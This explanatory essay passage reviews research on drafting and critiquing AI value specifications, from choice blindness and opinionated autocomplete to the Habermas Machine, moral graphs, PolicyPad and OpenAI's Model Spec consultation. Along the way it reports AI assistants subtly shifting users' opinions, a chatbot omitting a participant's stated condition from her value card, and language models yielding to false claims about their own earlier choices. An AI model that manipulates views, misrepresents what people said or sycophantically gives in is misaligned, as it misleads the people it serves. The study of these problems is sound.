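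The first experiment had 140 participants and the second had 232. In each, participants accepted about half the reversals. The table shows how often their later answers were on the opposite side of the scale from their original ones.

| What happened to the answer | Minutes later (first / second experiment) | A week later (first / second experiment) |
|---|---|---|
| The software left it alone | 11% / 13% | 12% / 17% |
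| The person corrected the reversal | 10% / 6% | 10% / 8% |
| The person accepted the reversal | 73% / 67% | 41% / 47% |

Minutes later, people's ratings had moved about 17 points further on a 100-point scale when they had accepted a reversed answer than when they had corrected it. Giving reasons for the false answer increased this difference by about another 10 points.

This is awkward for developers, who often ask critics for reasons. Participants who had to explain their answers did correct more of the reversals (53% against 44% in the first experiment, 56% against 46% in the second), but the difference was not reliable once the researchers accounted for other factors such as confidence. Asking for reasons may help people catch some mistakes while making them more attached to the ones they miss. It may be safer to ask a client why she objects to a rule than to have her justify one she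 has just approved.

### Suggestions that carry an opinion

A draft can also influence people without misreporting anything they said. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues had 1,506 people write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, running on the now outdated GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers set it to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

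In a survey soon afterwards, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. On average, the favourable assistant moved opinions by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical one by 0.19 in the other direction. These effects are small, and the survey can't show whether they lasted. Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it.

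In March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues published a larger study of over 2,500 people, covering topics such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale. Even people who accepted none of the suggestions shifted toward it. About three-quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

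The researchers tried a disclaimer like the ones chatbots carry about making mistakes, but people remained just as easy to sway. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning participants about the bias itself, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift either. But Bond and colleagues' warning that people forget half their objectives worked well, perhaps because it gave people something specific to do.

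Digital Watch also reports that the suggestions moved people more than ready-made arguments did. A finished list of principles resembles a ready-made argument, so it may influence people less than a tool that proposes rules while they are still forming their views. Reading alone can still have an effect. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), people who saw an AI summary above or among their search results moved toward its position on four public issues. Summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes more than those in the middle, which suggests that the order of principles in a draft could matter too.

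A suggestion can influence writers even if they reject it. For *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions, and analysed 1,291 sessions from Jakesch and colleagues' experiment. People who saw a suggestion on a topic had roughly four times the odds of writing about it, and 1.65 times the odds when counting only words they had typed themselves. Some of this association could arise because the assistant was continuing what people had already written. But people randomly assigned the critical assistant also wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone.

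One interviewee disliked the assistant's praise of social media and wrote counterarguments to it, but the AI had still chosen what the argument was about. Similarly, a client who reads five rules about safety might object to all five and never mention her garden or her church. People already have trouble noticing what a list omits, and this makes it harder. Most of the interviewees felt in charge throughout because they knew they could delete anything, and the client probably would too.

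None of these experiments gave people a draft of their own values, so applying the results to value specifications is an inference. The closest evidence comes from a study by Bond and colleagues, in which sample objectives made students overlook more objectives, but those samples didn't come from an AI.

### When the new view is better

A draft can change a critic's mind without unduly influencing them. Reflective equilibrium requires people to revise their judgements when they meet a good reason, and a draft can supply one. One of Bhat and colleagues' interviewees had meant to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong", and still thought these were real problems when watching the replay. Another said that misinformation and hate speech would not have come to mind without the AI. That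 interviewee may have recognised concerns they already had, like the students reading a master list.

Hall and colleagues suggest that their participants' ability to argue the other side may show flexibility, since many moral questions are complicated enough that a reasonable person might hold her opinion loosely. In Strandberg and colleagues' study, participants' views shifted more when they gave reasons, as one would expect if some found their own new arguments convincing.

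But the participants who only read the false answer aloud also shifted, without having to argue for it. Among those who explained an answer they had accepted, speaking for longer made no reliable difference. At least part of the change therefore seems to come from people falsely believing that they already held the view, which is a poor reason to keep it.

The evidence is less clear for writing suggestions. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that new information explains the whole effect, because people's posts leaned toward the assistant's side from the first sentence instead of moving there as arguments accumulated. But a single good point at the start could produce the same pattern, so we can't tell from their data whether a writer learned something or took the easiest sentence available.

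### Telling reflection from anchoring

Anchoring happens when a starting point pulls people's final answers toward it regardless of its merits. The clearest way to measure it is to give people opposed drafts at random. In an invented example, the home-care agency writes one rule that allows carers to tell relatives after a client has gone one day without food, and another that makes them wait seven days. Each client sees one version and changes the number as she likes. The draft's pull is then

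pull = (difference between the groups' final averages) / (difference between the drafts)

If the groups settle on three and four days, the pull is 1/6, or about 0.17. If they settle on two and six, it is about 0.67. A value of 0 means the starting number made no difference on average, and 1 means the groups ended up as far apart as the drafts were.

The opposed assistants in Jakesch and colleagues' study left people about 0.4 standard deviations apart. That shows influence but not necessarily anchoring, because each group had seen arguments for only one side, and careful people who hear different arguments may reasonably reach different conclusions. The agency could add a second round in which each group reads the other draft and the reasons for it. If the gap closes, clients were probably responding to reasons. If it remains, the draft they saw first is still affecting them. Even if the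 groups agree on a rule, it could still omit something that both missed.

Stability over time is a weaker test. A view that disappears within a week was probably not a considered one, but many of the reversals that Strandberg and colleagues tricked participants into accepting lasted that long. A person may have reflected on a lasting view or just got used to it.

A further test is whether people keep the new view after learning how they came to hold it. Hall's and Strandberg's teams explained the trick to participants but don't report asking for their opinions afterwards. Bhat and colleagues' interviewees defended some of the AI's ideas before the researchers told them that the assistant had been set up to take a side.

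In the 2026 study, people's opinions stayed shifted after a warning. They may have endorsed their new views, or the warning may have been too general. It did not specify which of a person's opinions had moved or how far, and people who thought the suggestions were balanced may have assumed it didn't apply to them. A more useful disclosure would show a client her earlier answer, the rule she later approved and the opposite rule that other clients had received.

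### What might help

Writing down their own values before reading a draft helps people find what it omits, but only partly protects them from its influence. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw the answer of a deliberately biased AI. They changed their answer on 33% of trials when the AI disagreed with them and 0.3% when it agreed. Those figures don't show how often people would have followed the AI if they had seen its answer first. It may also be more sensible to defer to a trained system about faces than about one's own values.

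Participants in Strandberg and colleagues' study had also answered first, only minutes earlier, but they still missed half the reversals because the software no longer showed their original answers. So the agency should keep each client's list and display it next to the draft. Naaman told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before using AI so that he at least knows the original idea was his.

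Rival drafts would make it clearer that the first one isn't the only possibility. Bhat and colleagues recommend showing writers several options and how each would change the text, but they haven't tested this. Two drafts from the same model may share the same gaps, so it would help to have a person write one, or to tell the model to argue from a different starting point. The agency should also vary which draft clients see first.

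Planting known errors, as the choice-blindness studies did, measures how closely people read. Suppose the agency reverses 10 rules that clients have already agreed to, and the clients catch 5. If they also object to 6 genuine mistakes, and the two kinds are equally easy to spot, the draft probably contains about 6 / 0.5 = 12 genuine mistakes, half still unnoticed. With only 10 planted errors, this estimate is rough, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 25. This method also doesn't measure whether people notice what the draft leaves out.

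The agency has to measure the catch rate with its own clients, since the rate differed so much between Wu's study and Hall and colleagues'. It should also point out every planted error before the session ends. Otherwise some clients may adopt the false rules. In Strandberg and colleagues' second experiment, even people who corrected a false answer drifted toward it if they had spent a long time on it.

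AI critics would have the same problem. Wu had 15 language models choose between two replies, then calmly told them they had chosen the other one. Nine almost always objected. But when Wu reminded the models of their actual choice and pressed them to change it, the typical model gave in about 91% of the time. Some models also relied on their own written reasons to remember what they had chosen. Without those reasons, one model accepted the false claim 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%.

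Asking people again later takes little effort and catches some undue influence. A week later, people had returned to their original side on more than half of the reversals they had accepted. They rarely changed sides on answers the software had left alone, so a change is usually meaningful. If the agency asked clients the same questions a week later without showing the draft, it might expose a similar share of the rules they had approved by mistake. The remaining mistaken approvals would look like settled opinions unless the agency had kept the clients' first answers for comparison.

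## Experiments with groups

The home-care agency has to write one set of rules for many clients, who won't all object to the same things. Suppose five clients read rule 3, which lets carers share information without consent to prevent likely serious harm. Joan objects because her son has stolen from her and she doesn't want him told anything. After the other four hear her reason, they agree that carers should never contact a relative whom the client has excluded. Martha objects to any disclosure, even if it would save her life, but the other four still want the rule.

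Joan and Martha each find that the draft lacks something that matters to her. For the group, Joan has found an omission, while Martha has revealed a conflict between people. The agency can tell an omission from a conflict by showing the other clients each proposed change and the reason for it, then asking whether they would accept it.

When one person gives opposite verdicts on matching cases, the draft may be missing a value, but two people who disagree with each other on those cases may each be perfectly consistent. Pooling everyone's verdicts would hide this difference. Take the earlier choice between telling a son about his father's meals (2 for safety, 1 for privacy) and declining to say (1 for safety, 2 for privacy). A client with weights of 3 for safety and 1 for privacy prefers telling him, by 7 points to 5. A client with the opposite weights prefers declining by the same margin.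 Averaging their weights gives 2 and 2 and produces a tie, although neither client thinks the choice is close.

### Group statements and private critiques

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system that drafts a statement for a group and revises it after members object. They call it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. In total, 5,734 adults in the UK took part in the experiments. They worked in groups of about five on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and in the main procedure they never spoke to each other:

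1. Each member privately writes an opinion, 65 words long on average.
2. A language model writes 16 candidate statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system picks the winner of this simulated election. It repeats the process to produce several statements.
3. Members rank those statements, and the top one goes back to them.
4. Each member privately writes a critique of it.
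5. The system drafts new statements using the critiques, and members rank these too.
6. Members choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The drafts are positions on public policy, not specifications for an AI. A group can endorse a statement that fairly describes its disagreement, which Tessler and colleagues accept as a form of common ground. But an assistant deciding whether to tell a son about his father's meals can't act on a statement that some clients would tell him and others would not.

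In one experiment, researchers randomly picked a member of each of 75 groups to be the human mediator, trained them, and offered them a bonus for writing statements the group preferred. Members preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. The AI's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, though no better at including the minority's view. The experiment had no critique round, so it compares first drafts by an AI with first drafts by people who were not professional mediators.

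The evidence about critique comes from other groups. In three sets of groups with 1,692 people altogether, members chose the revised statement over the first one between 64% and 68% of the time. They might have favoured it only because they had just put work into it. To check, the researchers had another 245 people write critiques and then rank statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which had been given the critiques. They ranked the statements that used the critiques higher, even after allowing for length. Everyone had made the same effort, so the improvement must have come from the critiques' content.

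### How much a minority counts

To measure whose opinions the statements reflected, Tessler and colleagues used a language model to place each text on a line running from disagreement to agreement with the question at issue. They then estimated how much weight each side's opinions had in the statement's position. In simplified form,

statement = (1 − m) × majority's position + m × minority's position

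The minority made up 29% of the average divided group. Its weight m was 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. On a scale where the minority's position is 0 and the majority's is 1, the statement moved toward the minority, from 0.71 to 0.64. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the minority criticises the first statement because it appeals to the majority.

This measures how far a statement leans but ignores whether it includes anyone's reasons, so Joan and Martha would both count as disagreeing with rule 3. A revision that adopted Joan's exception could fall at the same point on the line as one that only sounded more hesitant, even though only the first would keep her son from hearing about her.

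The statements moved toward the minority, but people moved more often toward the majority. Among rounds that began with disagreement, the majority grew in 29% to 32% and the minority in 20% to 26%. In one set of groups, the share in which everyone was on the same side rose from 23% to 39%. Groups that read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator did not converge.

Participants may have converged because they found a position they could all defend, or because they went along with a fluent draft. In two-thirds of rounds, participants said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups that saw more majority-leaning statements moved further toward the majority, and found no reliable relationship. This is somewhat reassuring, but a stronger test would randomly assign groups to opposing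 drafts, as Jakesch and colleagues did with individual writers.

The team repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, who met online for three weekly sessions. Members again preferred the revised statements, and their groups again became less divided. On some questions, opinion moved in the same direction across groups. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%. The sessions left out the expert testimony that citizens' assemblies usually include, and the machine doesn't check facts, so a group could agree on a statement based on a shared mistake.

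*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a later essay about the system, warns that the model may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. The simulated election gives each person an equal vote, but the model may cast some of these people's votes wrongly.

The essay also explains that the rule for combining preferences determines how much protection a minority gets. Suppose Martha scores one version of a privacy rule 1 out of 10 and the other four clients score it 9. A second version gets 6 from Martha and 7 from everyone else. Adding the scores favours the first version, by 37 to 34, while choosing the version that is best for the least satisfied person favours the second. The Habermas Machine uses rankings, so the first version would win because four of the five clients put it first, and the strength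 of Martha's objection would make no difference. But with rankings, nobody can gain influence by exaggerating a score.

*Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the experiment's statistics but argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation. Joan's case gives this argument some support. Her neighbours changed their minds when they heard about her son, and in a system of private critiques they would hear about him only if the model mentioned him in the statement.

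### Value cards

Klingefjord and colleagues record people's values separately and then ask how those values fit together, a method they call moral graph elicitation. They recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that someone might ask ChatGPT: what a Christian girl considering an abortion should do, how to get a 10-year-old to do his homework, or what weapons the rioters of 6 January used.

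A chatbot running on GPT-4 asked what the reply should take into account. If someone answered with a slogan, it asked about choices they had made and what they had paid attention to. It then drafted a value card with a title, a short summary and a list of things to look for. For instance, the card "Igniting Curiosity" lists signs of genuine curiosity and opportunities to guide users toward their passions as things for ChatGPT to notice. People could ask for changes until they were satisfied, and 97% of participants ended up with a card. If a new card seemed to express the same value as an existing one, the system showed the person the existing card and asked how well it fitted.

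One published transcript shows how a chatbot can fail to include a participant's correction. The participant began by saying that abortion is murder. After several questions, the chatbot drafted a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users follow their religious beliefs. She approved it on the condition that it applied only to Christians, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate hers. The chatbot replied that the card concerned only its conversations with her. She rejected this, and when it asked again she answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The chatbot thanked her and ended the interview without adding the condition to the card.

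Her exception would have been hard to accept in an assistant for the public, but leaving it out made her appear to support a principle she had twice refused to endorse. Klingefjord and colleagues present the move from slogans to personal values as protection against ideology, but in this case it also made a conflict between people look like agreement.

### Judging which value is wiser

The next step was to compare the cards. Klingefjord and colleagues call one value wiser than another in a given context if a person who learns to choose by the first no longer needs the second. The wiser value might clarify what was important about the other, or balance it with something else that matters. GPT-4 wrote short stories in which someone moves from one value to another, and participants said whether that person had become wiser. When a majority agreed, the researchers added a link between the two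 values. The resulting moral graph had 85 values and 100 links.

On the homework question, participants judged igniting curiosity wiser than instilling discipline. Both are meant to create a sense of achievement, and the reasoning was that curiosity does so more effectively.

Klingefjord and colleagues argue that such judgements are better than votes for reconciling values, because votes favour values that are already popular and don't reflect what people learn. They rank values with PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages. Each value passes part of its score to the values that people judged wiser, so support can build up along a chain of these judgements.

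In an invented example, 40 of 50 clients judge "ask the client first" wiser than "tell the family". Another 12 compare "ask the client first" with "ask the client first, unless she is in danger", and 8 of them judge the second version wiser. A count of direct votes puts "ask the client first" ahead by 40 to 8. A simple version of PageRank puts the second version on top, because it inherits the support for the first. This can promote a good refinement that few people have considered. It can also give those few people a lot of power, because if two of the eight had answered differently, there would have been no majority and no link between the two versions.

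The evidence that this works better than voting is thin. In the abortion scenario, 60 conversations came from people who said they had had or considered an abortion, and the value they expressed most often was "Informed Autonomy". As the researchers added more participants' judgements, this value rose to the top under PageRank but fell slightly when they counted direct votes. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the method recognises expertise. But this is only one value in one scenario, and someone who opposes abortion may not accept that having considered one makes a person's values wiser.

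The method also depends on voting, since each link requires a majority. Participants judge whether a particular change would be an improvement rather than which value they like, which may well produce more thoughtful answers. But GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change seem plausible, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. Showing half the participants a story with the change reversed would reveal how much of the agreement came from the writing.

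For trade-offs, the method works when someone has already found a value that covers both concerns. Participants judged neither igniting curiosity nor fostering a healthy family environment to be the better option, because no available value balanced the two. The graph gives no recommendation for unresolved conflicts like this, which Klingefjord and colleagues say arise about 4% of the time. If the judgements form a circle, with each value wiser than the last, they suggest using separate personalised models or taking a vote. A link also doesn't specify how much of one value to give up for another. Nearly every client might judge "respect privacy, but act on serious danger" wiser than "respect privacy" and still disagree about whether three missed meals are a serious danger.

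About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well, and 89% thought their value's position in the graph was fair when they saw it beside its neighbours. A participant could think the position fair without preferring the value above their own. Ratings were also higher than in two comparison exercises on Polis, in each of which 300 people voted on short statements. But only the moral-graph participants were interviewed about their own lives, so the interview alone could explain the difference.

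A direct test would be to rank the same cards by votes and by judgements of wisdom, build an assistant from each ranking, and ask people to compare the assistants' replies to new cases. Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet tested a model trained on their graph when they published.

### Experts writing rules together

In *PolicyPad* (Feng, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), critics worked together on rules for an AI, rather than separately as in private critiques and interviews. The project began with 15 weeks of workshops that OpenAI organised with outside researchers, in which nine mental health experts drafted rules for a chatbot. They had no model that followed their rules, so they couldn't see what a new rule would do. One expert worried that a rule that sounded good "may have an unanticipated consequence you don't realize". The group also spent a lot of time on wording.

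PolicyPad is a tool that connects a shared document to a chatbot that follows the rules in it. Each expert can privately try out the rules on example conversations, then bring a bad reply into the document for everyone to discuss. If the group rewrites the reply, an AI proposes a rule that would have produced something like the new version. The experts write most of the specification themselves.

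Twenty-two experts, ten in mental health and twelve in law, tested PolicyPad in eight groups of two to four. Each group spent 25 minutes with PolicyPad and 25 minutes with a simpler version that had the shared document and the chatbot but no built-in example conversations, checklist of goals or suggested rules. The groups wrote rules about tone in one session and firm limits on the chatbot's behaviour in the other, and the researchers varied the order.

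Many of the new rules were exceptions that came from professional practice:

- One mental health group let the chatbot offer empathy and reassurance but told it to refer people to a therapist when they seemed to need a treatment such as exposure therapy.
- Another group recommended a counselling technique called motivational interviewing, then ruled it out when someone was at immediate risk of harm.
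- A third wanted the chatbot to warn people early on that the conversation was not confidential.
- A law group told it to refer users to a lawyer if they wanted to share confidential information, which might be legally privileged.

Groups using PolicyPad wrote 40 rules (52% of their total) that contained something not found in OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules or in a set of principles from earlier workshops with lawyers. Groups using the simpler version wrote 10 (18%). These counts depend on judgement. Language models first screened the rules, then two members of the research team, who at first agreed only moderately, made the final decisions. Experts from other groups rated the two sets of rules about equally for importance and for how much they agreed with them. So the tool seems to have helped people find gaps in existing specifications, but there is no evidence that the resulting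 policies were better overall. Because PolicyPad added several features at once, the experiment can't show which of them helped.

Two law groups questioned whether a lawyer's professional duties should apply to an AI, and one participant pointed out that under those duties a chatbot could not even begin to suggest answers. But Feng and colleagues observed that participants rarely challenged one another, perhaps to be polite. The groups also accepted every rule the AI suggested. One participant explained that even imperfect suggestions gave the group ideas, which is a good reason to keep a suggestion in a working draft but not in a finished specification. A finished policy with no recorded objections could therefore reflect either agreement or politeness.

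### Starting from what went wrong

The 12 researchers who took part in *Co-Constructing Alignment* worked from diaries they had kept for two weeks while using AI as a research assistant. They were not given a draft, which they might have been too polite to criticise. The organisers also gave them no list of values, to avoid influencing their ideas.

Values rarely came up until something had gone wrong. One participant had asked the AI for advice on protecting distressed interviewees. It suggested that her study was failing to take lived experience seriously because it left out people in the middle of a mental health crisis. Her group then set a goal of working carefully and responsibly with vulnerable people, a concern that a general rule about helpful research advice could easily miss.

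Only one of the four groups explicitly named a trade-off, between reliability and sustainability. Trade-offs may have been rare in these diaries, or people may not notice them unless a case forces a choice. Each group also had to pick one kind of problem to work on in the second half of the workshop and drop the others. The analysis focused on what participants wrote and made, using transcripts only for context, so it may not show who gave way in a discussion.

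Some participants thought the right response to a bad answer was to stop using the AI for that task. No edit to a specification can address this objection, and a system that collects critiques only from its users will eventually receive none from people who hold this view.

### What becomes of a dissent

The four designs would probably treat Joan's and Martha's objections to rule 3 quite differently.

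| Design | Joan: never tell my son | Martha: never tell anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Group statement with private critiques | Survives if the model writes her exception into a statement that the others rank highly | Shifts the wording somewhat, or becomes a remark that some members disagree |
| Value cards and moral graph | Becomes a card about trust, which may leave out the exception | Keeps its own card, ranked below any value that a majority judge wiser |
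| Experts or clients writing together | Becomes a rule within minutes if she speaks up | Disappears if she keeps quiet, or if the group records only what it agreed |
| Diaries and workshops | Stays on record as a specific incident | Stays on record, possibly as a decision not to use the assistant |

Joan does best when the others can hear her story and test a new rule on it. Further discussion may only pressure Martha to give in, so she does best when the process keeps her view separate from theirs. The agency could therefore collect objections privately first, then discuss those that might point to omissions, and keep the original list of objections whatever the group decides.

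Some conflicts also go away once the agency stops looking for one rule that suits everyone. Martha's objection is mostly about her own information, so the assistant could follow her wishes in her case and rule 3 for everyone else. The agency needs a shared rule only where one client's choice affects other people, such as the carer who would have to watch Martha starve and tell nobody.

If a shared rule is unavoidable, the agency can mark it as contested, as Beltoft and colleagues propose, and ask Martha whether she accepts the rule and whether the note beside it describes her objection correctly. She may well reject the rule but agree that the note is accurate.

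## Public consultation on developers' specifications

The home-care agency can go back to Martha and check that it has understood her. A company with users around the world can't do that with everyone, so it has to consult a sample of people and decide what to do with their answers. Their critiques may improve its specification without giving the public any authority over it. For example, if the agency's manager reads Joan's complaint and writes her exception into rule 3, the rule improves, but the manager was free to ignore her.

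The most detailed example is OpenAI's consultation on its Model Spec, the published document that sets out how its models should behave. People, rather than an AI, wrote this specification. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), dozens of staff have contributed text, anyone at the company can propose a change, and people from several departments approve the final version. In the consultation, AI models interpreted the specification and drafted some of the amendments.

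### Ranking answers instead of reading rules

In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries judged how a chatbot should respond to requests on which people might reasonably disagree. About a third lived in the United States. They all had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, with four possible answers to each. OpenAI had generated three of the answers to represent different realistic opinions about the best response, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth. Participants ranked the answers, gave their reasons, scored some prewritten rubric items and wrote their own.

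The participants did not read the Model Spec, so to find out where they disagreed with it, OpenAI built the Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model that ranked the same four answers by how well they followed the Spec. If participants preferred an answer that the ranker had put last, their choice was an implicit critique of the Spec, or at least of the ranker's interpretation of it.

With this design, people don't have to study a long document. But OpenAI chose the prompts, and participants' rankings could reveal gaps only in the areas those prompts covered, as with the agency's test cases. Participants had some room to raise other concerns in their written reasons and rubric items.

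### What 80% agreement means

People agreed with GPT-5 Thinking's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

If agreement is counted over pairs of answers, a random ranker would score 50%. The highest possible score depends on how much people agree with one another. Suppose they split 80–20 on every pair. A ranker that always matched the majority would then score 80%, and rewriting the Spec could not raise the score. If they split 95–5, a score of 80% would mean that the ranker matched the minority on about one pair in six. A score of 80% could therefore come from a Spec that reflects majority opinion perfectly or from one that often goes against it.

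The ranker may also have been drawing on something other than the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preference data probably influenced how the ranker read the rules. A model trained this way might agree with people fairly often even without seeing the Spec. Running the ranker with and without the Spec would show how much of the agreement came from it.

Some rules leave a lot open to interpretation. OpenAI gives the example of a statement that the model should generally fulfil requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum", which could lead different readers to different rankings. GPT-5 Thinking decided which conversations were relevant to each section of the Spec, so the breakdown by topic also depends on its judgement.

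### Two routes to an amendment

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the largest disagreements into proposed changes. One was an automated loop, in which a reasoning model examined the rankings and written reasons, then drafted amendments to the Spec. The ranker applied each amended version, and the loop selected the proposals that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. One variant of the loop gave the drafting model large batches of conversations to find broad patterns, while another gave it a single conversation at a time to reason about subtler problems. The two variants produced many of the same proposals.

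The automated loop can only change the text, so it can't repair an application error, where the text is sound but the ranker misapplies it. The loop would add words to make up for one model's mistake, and a different model might not need those words or might misapply them too. OpenAI notes that results can change with the model used as the ranker.

Selecting amendments by their scores can also favor those that scored well by chance. Suppose the drafting model proposes 20 useless amendments, each with an independent 5% chance of appearing to help. The chance that at least one appears to help is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Testing the selected amendments on conversations not used to draft or choose them would expose most of the useless ones.

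In the researcher-led loop, a researcher read the participants' preferences as a whole and proposed changes. A reasoning model then judged whether people's written reasons supported, contradicted or were unrelated to the intention behind each change. In one conversation, the researcher inferred a preference that the automated loop missed: participants would want the assistant to take account of indirect signs of suicidal intent.

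OpenAI reports this as a single example, so it doesn't show how often the automated loop or the researcher missed such things. But the mistake is serious, and averages would hide it, because an amendment about veiled suicidal intent might affect a handful of rankings out of thousands and barely change the agreement score.

The researcher's method becomes impractical as the number of participants grows, and the researcher may read her own preferences into those of the participants. The reasoning model's check offers some protection against this, but people's reasons for ranking one answer, like the carer's edit in ConstitutionMaker, can fit several general rules. OpenAI accepts that the only way to be sure is to ask people directly about the proposed change and its effects on the model, which it did not do with the final proposals.

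### What OpenAI changed

Proposals from both routes went to OpenAI's internal reviewers, and the research team reworked them by hand along the way. The company treats a proposal as a clarification if the Spec's principles already supported what participants wanted but the wording left it open, and as a change of principle if the principles didn't support it.

A clarification about political content is the clearest example of an adopted change. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), an AI vendor's summary of the study, gives the wording before and after. The old text allowed "general persuasive political content" that didn't exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new text allows content for "an unspecified or broad audience" on the same condition, whatever the topic, politician or party. This rules out a cautious reading of the old text, that a speech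 about voting in general was allowed but one for a particular candidate was not.

OpenAI declined two changes that many participants wanted. One would have allowed more political content tailored to particular people or groups, but OpenAI thought the risk of large-scale individualised political targeting was too great. The other would have allowed erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed with that aim but wanted more research and better safeguards first. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the same account of both decisions.

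The version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) published two months later, on 27 October, shows what became of these proposals.

| Subject | OpenAI's decision | Text in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | Adopted as a clarification | Allowed whatever the topic, politician or party |
| Political content tailored to a person or group | Not adopted | Still prohibited |
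| Erotica for consenting adults | Put off until safeguards are ready | Still prohibited outside contexts such as science, news and art |

The October version also has a new example about pseudoscience, one of the subjects on which participants and the ranker had disagreed. A user asks for a paragraph arguing that "conversion therapy" for gay and trans people is outdated and harmful. The approved answer criticises the practice and adds that this criticism doesn't condemn any religion or group, while a refusal counts as a violation. The same section of OpenAI's April version had no such example, so an interpreter might have treated the request as too close to hateful content. The timing and subject suggest that the consultation influenced the addition, but the Spec doesn't give a reason for it.

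Not every improvement made that autumn came from participants. In the April version's approved response, the assistant simply refuses to write a letter playing on a neighbour's political insecurities. In the October version, it still refuses but offers to help with a letter that isn't personally targeted. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list this new style of refusal separately from the changes based on public input. The notes of 12 September 2025 credit the collective alignment process with "several other improvements" but don't list them.

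The erotica passage barely changed. In both versions, OpenAI says it is exploring how to allow such content in age-appropriate settings and mentions that many users and developers had supported this after the first Model Spec came out in May 2024. Participants' support therefore confirmed what the company already knew. The company still needed a safe way to act on that support, which a ranking exercise couldn't provide.

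Later revisions either have a different stated origin or none. In October 2025, OpenAI added guidance on delusions, mania and emotional reliance on the assistant, and in December it added principles for users aged 13 to 17. Its update of 18 August 2026 clarified, among other things, how the assistant should relate to teenagers and respond to false premises. OpenAI doesn't mention another public consultation in its notes on these three updates, although people outside the company may have influenced them in other ways.

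A change to the Spec may also take time to affect users. OpenAI usually writes the document to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models, and training can lag behind the text or produce the wrong behaviour. In March 2026 the company released tests that compare its models' behaviour with the text. The consultation measured people's agreement with the Spec, not with the behaviour of a model trained on the revised version.

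### What participants did not have to weigh

OpenAI says participants judged differences between answers in isolation, without weighing one principle against another. For example, they could favour erotica without having to consider children's safety or whether some users would come to rely emotionally on the assistant.

In one Model Spec example, a 41-year-old father of two daughters plans to vote for Candidate X and asks the assistant to change his mind. A response written specifically for him might well be the most helpful of four answers, and a participant could sensibly rank it first. The Spec prohibits it because otherwise anyone could get tailored propaganda by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. The assistant may still give him general arguments for the other candidate and information relevant to his interests.

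Someone who ranks the tailored answer first is judging one conversation, and may not have considered what would happen if the assistant treated every such request the same way. OpenAI therefore had a good reason not to turn that ranking directly into a rule. The decision is also consistent with OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions*, which prohibit individualised campaign messages even if a person reviews them before they go out.

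But participants didn't weigh the wider effects of the changes OpenAI adopted either. If the company follows the public's isolated judgements when it agrees with them and sets them aside when it doesn't, the consultation can't do much to correct the company's own mistakes.

A follow-up question would help separate a hasty preference from a real disagreement. OpenAI could explain the problem of impersonation to participants and ask whether they still wanted tailored political answers. Many might change their minds, as Joan's neighbours did once they heard about her son. Those who didn't would be rejecting the company's view of the trade-off, and OpenAI would know it was overruling them on a matter of principle.

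Reporting how the answers divided would also help. OpenAI concentrated on preferences shared across the crowd and left disagreement for later research. That is a reasonable way to find unclear wording, because people with different politics may find the same sentence confusing, but it works badly for a rule that most people like and a few have good reason to fear. A thousand people is also a small sample of the world's population, and requiring participants to read English excluded most people.

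### Principles from the public, objections from outside

Collective Constitutional AI, the 2023 project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, started from statements that Americans proposed and voted on. Anthropic's researchers compared the resulting constitution with the company's own.

Anthropic estimated that the public's principles and its own overlapped by roughly half in their concepts and values. The public's principles put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. They also tended to describe desired behaviour, while Anthropic's more often described behaviour to avoid. No AI had drafted either text, and the participants weren't correcting Anthropic's version. The comparison works more like Bond and colleagues' master lists, because the public's list showed what Anthropic's had left out or given less attention.

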